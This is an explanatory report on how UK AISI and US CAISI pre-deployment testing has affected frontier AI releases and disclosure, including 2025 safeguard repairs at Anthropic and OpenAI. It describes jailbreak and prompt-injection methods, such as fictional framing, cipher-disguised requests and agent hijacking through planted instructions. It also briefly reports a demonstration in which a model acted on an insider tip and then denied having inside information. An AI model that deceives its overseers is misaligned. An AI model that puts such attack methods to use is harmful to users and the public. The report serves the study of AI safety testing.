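# How government testing of AI models has affected releases and public disclosure

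## Who tests AI models for governments, and when

Since late 2023 the British and American governments have employed specialists to test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. The main testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department known as CAISI, the abbreviation of the second of its three names. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks, and how well the safeguards against such misuse work. AISI also examines whether a model might act against the wishes of the people running it. Testing by an outside body before a model reaches the public is usually called pre-deployment testing.

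Neither body licenses models. Companies submit them voluntarily, and neither AISI nor CAISI has the job of approving a release.

### The two bodies

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October 2023. A week later, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that AISI would be a more permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, an existing government team. On 14 February 2025, Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, announced AISI's new name, the AI Security Institute, at a conference in Munich. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. AISI had about two dozen researchers in early 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. It belonged to the Department for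 Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established after its 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement science agency. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had passed under the guise of national security, but promised that CAISI would keep commercial systems secure. By October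 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

The American centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. One director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that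 three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Congress may yet make the centre more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law.

British ministers ruled out a regulatory role for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in its founding paper. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that AISI would not designate any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Three months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described its own work as "a secondary check" and told developers that its feedback came with no warranty of accuracy.

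NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of CAISI, also refers to voluntary agreements with developers. Its list of duties includes serving as the industry's main point of contact in the US government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. So CAISI both tests the companies' models and is responsible for protecting some of their interests abroad. In August 2026 the White House finalised another voluntary framework, for testing the most advanced models. It had still not published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

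### The voluntary agreements

AISI's access to unreleased models goes back to the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed there to collaborate on safety testing. By the following spring, AISI had tested one leading model before its release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which does not name the model.

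On 29 August 2024 the American centre announced separate signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, each giving it access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The centre also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, in close collaboration with AISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST's announcement does not oblige either company to act on what the testers tell it.

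On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST reported that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It did not list the models, so outsiders cannot match the evaluations to particular launches. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government may take part. NIST expects the agreements to drive "voluntary product improvements", which leaves companies to decide whether to change their products.

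### What testers look for

A finding is a result that a tester reports. It may concern a model's capabilities, its safeguards or its behaviour.

A capability finding describes what a model can do when nothing holds it back. For example, AISI's researchers found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Question sets are quick to run, because another AI model can mark the answers against an expert's notes. Harder tests give the model software tools and a task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it has to find an item testers have hidden in a computer system, and in a cyber range it attacks a whole simulated network. The slowest method is the uplift study, in which testers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than with existing tools such as web search.

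Tests can easily understate a model's capabilities, since a better prompt or better tools might have drawn more from it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from late 2024, says the institute's researchers had "a long way to go" before they could claim to get as much from a model as a motivated attacker might.

Safeguard findings describe how well a model's safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure to stop people using a model for harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who has access. Many developers add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the classifier can block the reply even if the main model would have answered.

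A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might ask for harmful instructions as dialogue for a scientist in a novel. Such a jailbreak may work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. It could be a block of text that a user can paste above any question about biological weapons to get an answer. Testers consider universal jailbreaks more serious because anyone who has one needs no further skill to get around the safeguards.

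Early tests found weak safeguards. Before the Bletchley summit, AISI worked with the company Faculty AI on ways around a language model's safeguards. Basic prompting broke them immediately, and more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. In some cases the safeguards did not respond to the harmful request at all, so no jailbreak was needed. When AISI tested several publicly available models in April 2024, it found that they too were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

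Behaviour findings describe what a model tends to do, especially when it works with little supervision. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems, gave one of the demonstrations at the Bletchley summit. Its researchers had a language model manage a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading is illegal, pressured it with news that the firm might go bankrupt, and then gave it an insider tip. The model bought the shares 70% of the time, and when its simulated manager asked about inside information, it often denied having any. This was one invented scenario, and AISI warned that it did not measure how likely such conduct would be in real use. Behaviour findings in general have this limitation because a tendency, unlike a jailbreak that either works or fails, may depend on the details of the test.

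### One test from start to finish

AISI prepares for a test before it has access to the model, so that testing can start as soon as access is granted. It designs the experiments, has senior researchers and outside advisers review them, and drafts the format of the report. It also gives each company and each exercise a code name and restricts information to the staff who need it.

The company then gives evaluators access to the model. They can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. To test the safeguards themselves, however, they need the safeguards in place, in close to the form that will be released. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. It also wants to be able to switch the safeguards on and off, train the model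 further, and talk to the company's own testers about their results. CAISI works similarly, and according to NIST, developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Next comes a limited period of testing. In late 2024 AISI described a pilot scheme with three levels of effort:

| Level | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
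| Standard | Manual work to draw out capabilities, new attack strategies, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one level of testing triggers the next. Testing a model at all three levels would take a month or more, and AISI acknowledged that there is often little time before a launch. It considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, which would give testers more time but leave some doubt about whether the results hold for the released model.

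The testers then report privately to the developer, before the release if possible. The developer decides whether to repair a safeguard, change the model, delay the launch or carry on as planned. It may also use the results as evidence for its risk rating, which is the developer's own judgement, under its safety policy, of whether the model has reached a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger safeguards. A developer might conclude, for instance, that a new model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and its policy would then require stricter filters before release.

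When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The company chooses how much of a private test report to include in the card. It might write, for example, that AISI spent a week looking for jailbreaks and found one, and that the company then changed a filter, or it might write only that AISI had tested the model.

Sometimes the government body publishes its own report, either when the model is released or later. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that it aimed to publish only a selection of its results and would hold back proprietary, sensitive and national security information. A year later, Peter Kyle said that he had instructed AISI to test models from any country, and that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle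 at the Munich Security Conference*). CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News.

Most of what would show whether a test had any effect therefore happens in private, between the company's handover of the model and its launch. A test's effect is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Even a repair made a day after a government report might already have been under way. To judge whether a finding mattered, the public has only a launch date, a system card and, occasionally, a government report.

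## What a test can change, and what would show it

A government test can have five kinds of effect. The developer may repair a safeguard; set, change or confirm a risk rating; or delay, narrow or reverse a release. The developer or the government may tell the public something that would otherwise have stayed private. Or the test may change only their confidence in the model, and their plans stay the same. One finding can have several of these effects. For example, a company might delay a launch to repair a filter and then describe both the delay and the repair in its system card.

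### Five kinds of effect

A repair is a change to a safeguard that makes a reported weakness harder to exploit. If testers find a universal jailbreak that gets past a company's classifier, the company could block only its exact wording, or it could retrain the classifier to block reworded versions too. Both are repairs, though the second is stronger. If the testers instead attack the classifier for two weeks and fail to get past it, or check a fix that company engineers made a month earlier, they have confirmed a safeguard rather than repaired one, because their work didn't make it any stronger.

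A test affects a model's risk rating when the developer relies on the result to set that rating. A developer with no settled view may base its rating on the result. One that had provisionally rated the model as low-risk may raise the rating, or keep it and cite the outside result as support. The rating can change without any change to safeguards. If a higher rating leads the developer to add safeguards, the test result has led to both changes.

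*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release, gated access and hosted access among developers' alternatives to simply launching a model or shelving it. A company narrows a release when it gives the model to fewer people than planned or leaves out some functions, and reverses a release when it withdraws the model after launch. Limits on access are also safeguards, so narrowing a release overlaps with repairing a safeguard. It is useful to distinguish them by whether the change affects who gets the model, or when. For example, a company has repaired a safeguard if the same customers get the model on the same day with a better filter, but has narrowed the release if only vetted laboratories get it.

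A test informs the public when somebody publishes a fact about the model that the company would have kept to itself, so naming the tester is not enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and distinguishes four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review occurred, a summary report and a detailed report. A bare statement protects company secrets, but the paper argues that it provides very little accountability, since readers learn none of the findings. Even a detailed report on a government test may add little beyond a second source if the company had already planned to publish the same weakness from its own tests.

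Sometimes a test changes only how confident people are. Company staff may trust a filter more after outsiders fail to break it, or officials may worry more about the next model. Confirming a risk rating is similar, except that the company relies on the result in a formal judgement. A test can also have no effect, for example if the report arrives after launch and no decision-maker reads it.

### The scale of evidence

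Public evidence for any of these effects ranges from a bare mention of a test to papers written inside the company at the time.

| What the evidence establishes, from weakest to strongest | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The test took place | Whether it found anything |
| The finding reached the developer before release | Whether the developer acted on it |
| A change followed | Whether the developer would have made the change anyway |
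| The developer credits the finding | Whether the credit is accurate or merely polite |
| The tester confirms that the change works | Why the developer made the change |
| An independent record shows that the decision turned on the finding | Whether the record is complete |

Officials who evaluate public policies face the same difficulty, since they often have only one case and nothing to compare it with. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), a guide to methods for such work, sorts evidence by how much it should change an evaluator's mind. A "straw in the wind", such as a mention in a system card that a test took place, barely changes how likely an explanation is. A "hoop test" is a condition that an explanation has to meet. If the company received the test report only after the launch, the findings cannot have changed the launch, but an early report proves little by itself.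 A "smoking gun", such as an internal message ordering a delay because of the government's finding, strongly supports an explanation, though its absence does little to refute that explanation. Outsiders seldom see such messages, so they cannot conclude much from not having seen one.

The best evidence would establish one explanation and rule out the others. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely have such evidence.

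A government retest ranks high on the scale because it doesn't rely on the company's own account of the repair. It can show whether the repair works, but not why the company made it. A case can therefore have strong evidence on one of these questions and weak evidence on the other. For example, testers may have confirmed a fix that the company would have made anyway, or a board may have delayed a launch because of a finding and then approved a repair that nobody outside the company checked.

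Outsiders would learn more under the arrangements that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Evaluators would have access comparable to employees' and would test whether fixes keep working. They would report publicly at least every quarter and list the recommendations that the company had not yet addressed. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress. Readers could then match each finding to the company's response. By September 2026, private organisations, not governments, had carried out two short assessments from inside a company, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

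### Sequence, credit and cause

If a change follows a finding, that is weak evidence that the finding caused it. For repairs, it is almost no evidence, because testers can report a flaw only while it still exists. Any repair of a reported flaw therefore comes after the report, regardless of who prompted it. Outside testers may also get the model only shortly before launch, when the company's own staff are looking for the same flaws.

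The main volume of the UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) distinguishes tracking whether a policy's intended benefits occur from evaluating whether the policy caused them. Counting the safeguards that companies repaired after government tests is only tracking. Showing that the tests caused the repairs requires an estimate of what the companies would have done without the tests.

A test can also have an effect before it happens. A company that expects government specialists to attack a filter in June has a reason to strengthen it in May. Charnock and colleagues make a similar argument for unannounced inspections, since the possibility of one could encourage developers to keep up good practice. Test reports would not show these improvements, because the testers would never see the weaker version.

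When a developer thanks a government tester for finding a flaw, that is better evidence that the test led to a change than timing alone, because the company knows why it made the change and is admitting that the flaw existed. But the company may also have a commercial reason to give thanks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect developers that pass rigorous outside audits to gain a competitive advantage, particularly when selling to governments and regulated industries. A company that thanks a government tester can hope for some of the same benefit. They also note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve private information. A company can therefore publicise flaws it fixed quickly and omit findings it disputed.

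Governments also have reasons to claim credit. Kanishka Narayan, as Britain's AI minister, spoke of working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", Computer Weekly reported. That may well be accurate, but ministers like to show that an institute is worth its budget. Testers depend on companies' goodwill for access, as Brundage and colleagues point out, which gives them a reason to describe the relationship as fruitful. Agreement between a company and its tester is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between disinterested sources.

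When a company credits outside testers, the credit is better evidence that a test had an effect if it is specific or embarrassing. Outsiders can check a statement that names the flaw and dates the report, and a company makes itself look worse by conceding that its own staff missed the problem. A line thanking partners for valuable feedback is weaker evidence because it is vague and doesn't embarrass the company. Silence is poor evidence that a test had no effect, because companies sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them.

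### An invented case: a flaw fixed before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 30 June. On 20 June government testers report a universal jailbreak that gets the model to explain how to grow dangerous bacteria. The company's engineers retrain the classifier on 26 June. Two days later the testers try the jailbreak again, along with forty reworded versions, and every attempt fails. The model launches on time, and in the system card the company thanks the testers for the finding.

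This case has everything on the scale except an independent record of why the company acted. The claim is that the model would have launched with the flaw without the report. The rival explanation is that the company would have fixed the flaw by 30 June anyway, because its own staff had found the jailbreak or were about to.

The annex to the Magenta Book describes a way of weighing such claims called Bayesian updating. It needs three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. In terms of odds, the rule is:

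odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

An outsider might start at even odds, or 50%, that the testers' report prompted the fix. The date of the fix doesn't change those odds, since the fix would come after the report on either explanation. Perhaps a company would thank the testers 80% of the time if their report had prompted the fix, and 40% of the time, out of courtesy or for publicity, if the fix was coming anyway. Thanks would then be twice as likely if the report had prompted the fix, so receiving them raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. The successful retest is good evidence that the jailbreak no longer works, but it doesn't change the 67%, because a sound fix would pass whether or not the report had prompted it.

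Suppose an independent reviewer then reads the engineers' log. If the government's report prompted the repair, there might be a 90% chance that the log has no earlier entry about the flaw. If the repair was coming anyway, the chance might be only 10%. Finding no earlier entry would multiply the odds that the report prompted the repair by nine, to 18:1, or about 95%. Finding an entry from early June would instead divide the original odds by nine, lowering the probability to about 18%. The report could still have prompted the repair in that case, because the engineers might have logged the flaw but given it low priority until the report arrived.

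Someone more sceptical, who started at 20%, would reach only 33% after the thanks but 82% after seeing a log with no earlier entry. These inputs are made up, and the annex warns that the method is only as rigorous as the probabilities put into it. But the log would be much more informative than the thanks under most plausible numbers.

Both explanations may also be partly true. The company's staff may have known of the jailbreak and planned to block its exact wording, then decided to retrain the classifier because of the government's report. The test would then have contributed to a better repair without being the only reason for it. The annex allows claims of contribution if the evaluator has also assessed the other influences.

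### An invented case: a clean result and a launch on time

A second company has tested whether its new model can help with biological weapons, and the results are unclear. Its staff think there is a 20% chance that the model could give a novice real help. Company policy requires a four-week launch delay for any chance above 10%, so that engineers can build stricter filters. Government specialists, who know more about such weapons than the company does, then test the model for two weeks and find no sign that it could give a novice real help. The model launches on the planned date. In its system card, the company writes one sentence saying that the government tested the model.

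The clean result led the company to launch on the planned date, although from outside the test seems to have changed nothing except perhaps the company's confidence. Suppose the government's test would catch a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 60 of them. It would also give a clean result for 720 of the 800 harmless ones. Of the 780 models with clean results, 60 would be dangerous, or just under 8%. The clean result therefore lowers the risk from 20% to below the company's limit. Without the test, the company would have launched four weeks later and with stricter filters.

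In practice, companies rarely set such precise limits. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found that companies' risk thresholds are often implicit in the protections they choose. But it also reported that three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Where doubt alone leads a company to take costly precautions, a convincing outside test that finds no dangerous capability can make them unnecessary.

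If the company's own estimate had been 5%, it would have launched on time even without the government's test, and the clean result would only have added confidence. The public would have seen the same launch date and the same sentence in the system card. But the test could still have changed the decision, because a bad result would have raised the estimate to about 27% and delayed the launch.

A clean result can also do harm. If a rushed test caught only 40% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 14%, which is still above the limit. A company that mistook the rushed test for a thorough one might launch a model that it should have held back under its own policy. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that quicker tests may produce false negatives, missing real dangers.

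To learn which of these things had happened, an outsider would need the documents behind the company's decision. Some companies' rules should produce these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that requires executives who decide to release a model to send the board their decision, the company's report on the model's capabilities and any outside feedback. If those documents showed that the company's own tests had left the release decision open and the government's result had settled it, they would be strong evidence that a launch on the planned date had depended on the government's test.

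## Safeguards repaired after government testing in 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of weaknesses that AISI and CAISI had found in their safeguards, and of the repairs that followed. Anthropic's account covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and OpenAI's covers GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out computer tasks for its user. These are the two best-documented sets of repairs after government tests, though almost all the detail comes from the companies themselves.

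### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or similar weapon, but it could not rule this out. The main new safeguard was a set of "Constitutional Classifiers". To build them, Anthropic's researchers sort uses of the model into prohibited and permitted ones, have a language model write examples of each, and train the classifiers on those examples. Anthropic conceded in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the launch, that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

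AISI and CAISI tested several versions of these classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they received models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also received the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, the list of prohibited requests and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. The testers could use the scores to tell whether a failed attack was getting closer to working, while an ordinary attacker sees only whether the model answers. They were in daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases.

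Anthropic described five kinds of weakness that the testers found before and after release. Some prompt injections, which are instructions planted to mislead an AI system, got past the early classifiers, and Anthropic patched them. Requests disguised with ciphers also got through, so the company improved its detection of disguised content generally. Other universal jailbreaks obscured both the request and the answer, and Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters. The testers had also built software that automatically strengthens weak attacks. It had recently produced an effective universal jailbreak, and Anthropic was still working on a response in September.

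The remaining discovery had the largest effect. The testers developed a sophisticated universal jailbreak that the standard detection methods missed. Anthropic reported that the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the underlying class of weakness rather than just block that one attack.

Anthropic did not say which institute made each finding or when. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the company repaired a given weakness before or after releasing Opus 4.

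### Patching an attack and redesigning a safeguard

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) had explained the difference between these two responses. A patch adjusts the classifiers without major changes to the rest of the system and often takes one to ten days. An attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may require a new type of defence or a new architecture, which takes weeks or months.

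Anthropic's engineers can patch a jailbreak by having a language model write many variations on it and then retraining the classifier on them. To test this method, they took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack tests, trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and tried the newer half against it. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected some future attacks to get around such patches altogether.

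*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign at Anthropic. The old system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers without seeing the requests. An answer can look harmless by itself but plainly harmful next to the request, so the researchers replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the request. People hired to attack the two systems found 13 serious weaknesses in the old one over 695,000 attempts and 2 in the new one over 226,000, a fall of just over half in the rate per attempt. They found four universal jailbreaks in the old system, after 27 hours on average, and one in the new system, after 100 hours.

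These counts are small enough that luck could explain part of the improvement. At the old system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious weaknesses, rather than two. The final version did better still, with one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. It also needed much less computing power, because a simple check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the full classifier.

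The paper is good evidence of what a redesign can achieve, but much weaker evidence that government testers caused this one. It is unclear whether this is the restructuring that Anthropic credited to them in September. The weaknesses are similar, and Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system. But they attribute the discovery of the weaknesses to "our additional testing" and do not say whose finding prompted the redesign. Anthropic's May report had also already listed part of the solution, classifiers that read a model's internal activity, as one possible way to strengthen its defences.

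### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and added a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology. A second AI model, the monitor, then checks those conversations and can block an answer. OpenAI also bans users who persistently seek dangerous material.

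OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes access at least as deep as Anthropic gave. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's written reasoning. It also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test one part of the system at a time, and disabled the bans that would have locked the testers out. The two teams met roughly every week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

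AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards in four rounds, the first few using an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. It found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI patched all seven before launching the product. It also promised to share the updated system with AISI for further testing, so the launch did not wait for AISI to check the final version.

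By September, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers. Flaws in the product's configuration meant that harmful material could pass in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the configuration to close those gaps. It also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitor. OpenAI said its staff had assessed every report, but did not say that every report led to a repair.

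GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, so improving those monitors could protect both. AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's trained refusals. The monitor caught the output of most of them, but one got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes it as still "being patched" at release. OpenAI argued that anyone developing that attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account.

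### A security flaw in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI tested whether an outsider could turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. Early access helped its staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, the flaws would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

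At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which NIST defines as planting malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a website. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The product was already public, so this repair could only shorten the time during which someone else might find the same flaws. OpenAI did not say whether anyone had found them.

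### How strong the evidence is

The table sets out the main findings. "Confirmed by" refers to who has publicly vouched for the change, not to who made it.

| Model | Tester | Stage | Kind of finding | Change made | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI | Before or after release (not specified) | Prompt injection | Patched | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI | Not specified | Universal jailbreak that standard detection missed | Safeguard restructured | Anthropic |
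| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI | Not specified | Disguised requests and answers | Detection and filters improved | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | AISI and CAISI | Shortly before September 2025 | Universal jailbreak found with automated software | In progress | Nobody yet |
| ChatGPT Agent | AISI | Before release | Seven universal jailbreaks | All patched | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | After release | Two security flaws, combined with agent hijacking | Fixed within one business day | OpenAI |
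| GPT-5 | AISI | Before release | One jailbreak past every layer | Patch unfinished at release | Nobody at release |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | May to August 2025 | More than a dozen reports in total, including configuration flaws | Product, enforcement and classifier changes | OpenAI, which also relayed AISI's view of the overall improvement |

All the completed repairs reach the level on the scale of evidence at which the developer credits the finding. Anthropic was unusually explicit about the restructured safeguard, naming the discovery as the reason for the work. But without dates, outsiders cannot check the order of finding, repair and release. The patches for GPT-5 and for Anthropic's latest jailbreak rank lower because they were unfinished when the companies described them.

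The seven jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent are better documented. In July, two months before the joint publicity, OpenAI disclosed how many there were, named the tester and gave the status of the repairs. AISI's work with OpenAI also comes close to the next level, at which the tester confirms that the change works. OpenAI reported AISI's view that the safeguards as a whole had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while the testers were developing it. But this is the company's report of the tester's opinion of the whole system, and it does not establish that AISI retried each of the seven jailbreaks after the patches.

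The speed of the fix to the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent is stronger evidence that government testing prompted it than the order of events is. If OpenAI's engineers would otherwise have fixed the flaws on a random day in the next 60 working days, the chance of their doing so on the first day would have been only 1 in 60. The figure of 60 is invented, but coincidence is an unlikely explanation for such a quick fix. Even if the engineers already knew of the flaws, they might have considered them harmless, as CAISI did at first, until they saw a working attack.

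None of the repairs reaches the top of the scale, because no independent record of the decisions is public.

The institutes' own accounts add little. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published on the same day as the company accounts, confirmed that AISI had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies for the details. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) went further and agreed that there had been "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". But it gave no findings, dates or retest results, and CAISI had its own reasons to welcome the credit.

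AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the model with stronger safeguards. The report did not name the models, so the result cannot confirm a particular repair by Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The improvement may not have come from government reports. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI attributed a large difference in robustness to companies' "dedicated investment" in protection against some misuse requests.

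### Company accounts and other testers

The companies wrote both accounts and chose what to put in them. Every example shows a tester finding a problem and a company responding well. Neither company mentioned a finding it had disputed or decided not to act on, or said what share of all the findings its examples represented. The companies also had something to promote. Anthropic encouraged other developers to work with the institutes, and OpenAI listed greater adoption of AI among the benefits of the collaboration.

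Some of the admissions are specific and unflattering. Anthropic conceded that testers had bypassed its classifiers entirely. OpenAI conceded that a product already in public use had flaws that could let an attacker impersonate its customers, and that it had released GPT-5 before finishing a patch. The companies published on the same day, which made the admissions less embarrassing because neither had to admit weaknesses while its rival stayed silent. On balance, the admissions are good evidence that the flaws existed and that the companies worked on them, but they don't show how often a government finding leads to a repair.

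Someone else might also have found the same flaws. Anthropic was paying outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers. By May 2025 this bug bounty and other attack tests had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic had remedies. The company had also begun building automated attack tests and moving the classifiers onto more capable models. Some of the improvements that followed the government tests would probably have come anyway, perhaps later or in a different form.

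OpenAI likewise had others attack ChatGPT Agent. It recruited 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who sent in 179 submissions. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk, and OpenAI either patched them or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the product and found three weaknesses, each of which defeated only some layers of protection. AISI's seven universal jailbreaks look more serious, but OpenAI did not say whether the other testers had attacked the same version as AISI. FAR.AI may have faced safeguards that OpenAI had already strengthened because of AISI's reports.

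GPT-5 offers a better comparison. FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing it and found one potential way past the monitor, but the attack made the answers much worse. Participants on a testing platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of them and that the other two were grading errors. Of the outside testers whose results OpenAI described, only AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer without a reported loss of quality. That makes it less likely that OpenAI would have learned of the flaw from someone else at the time. But AISI also had the monitor's reasoning and details of its design, which OpenAI did not report giving to FAR.AI or Gray Swan. AISI's result may be due to this deeper access as much as to its skill.

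## Weaknesses still present at launch

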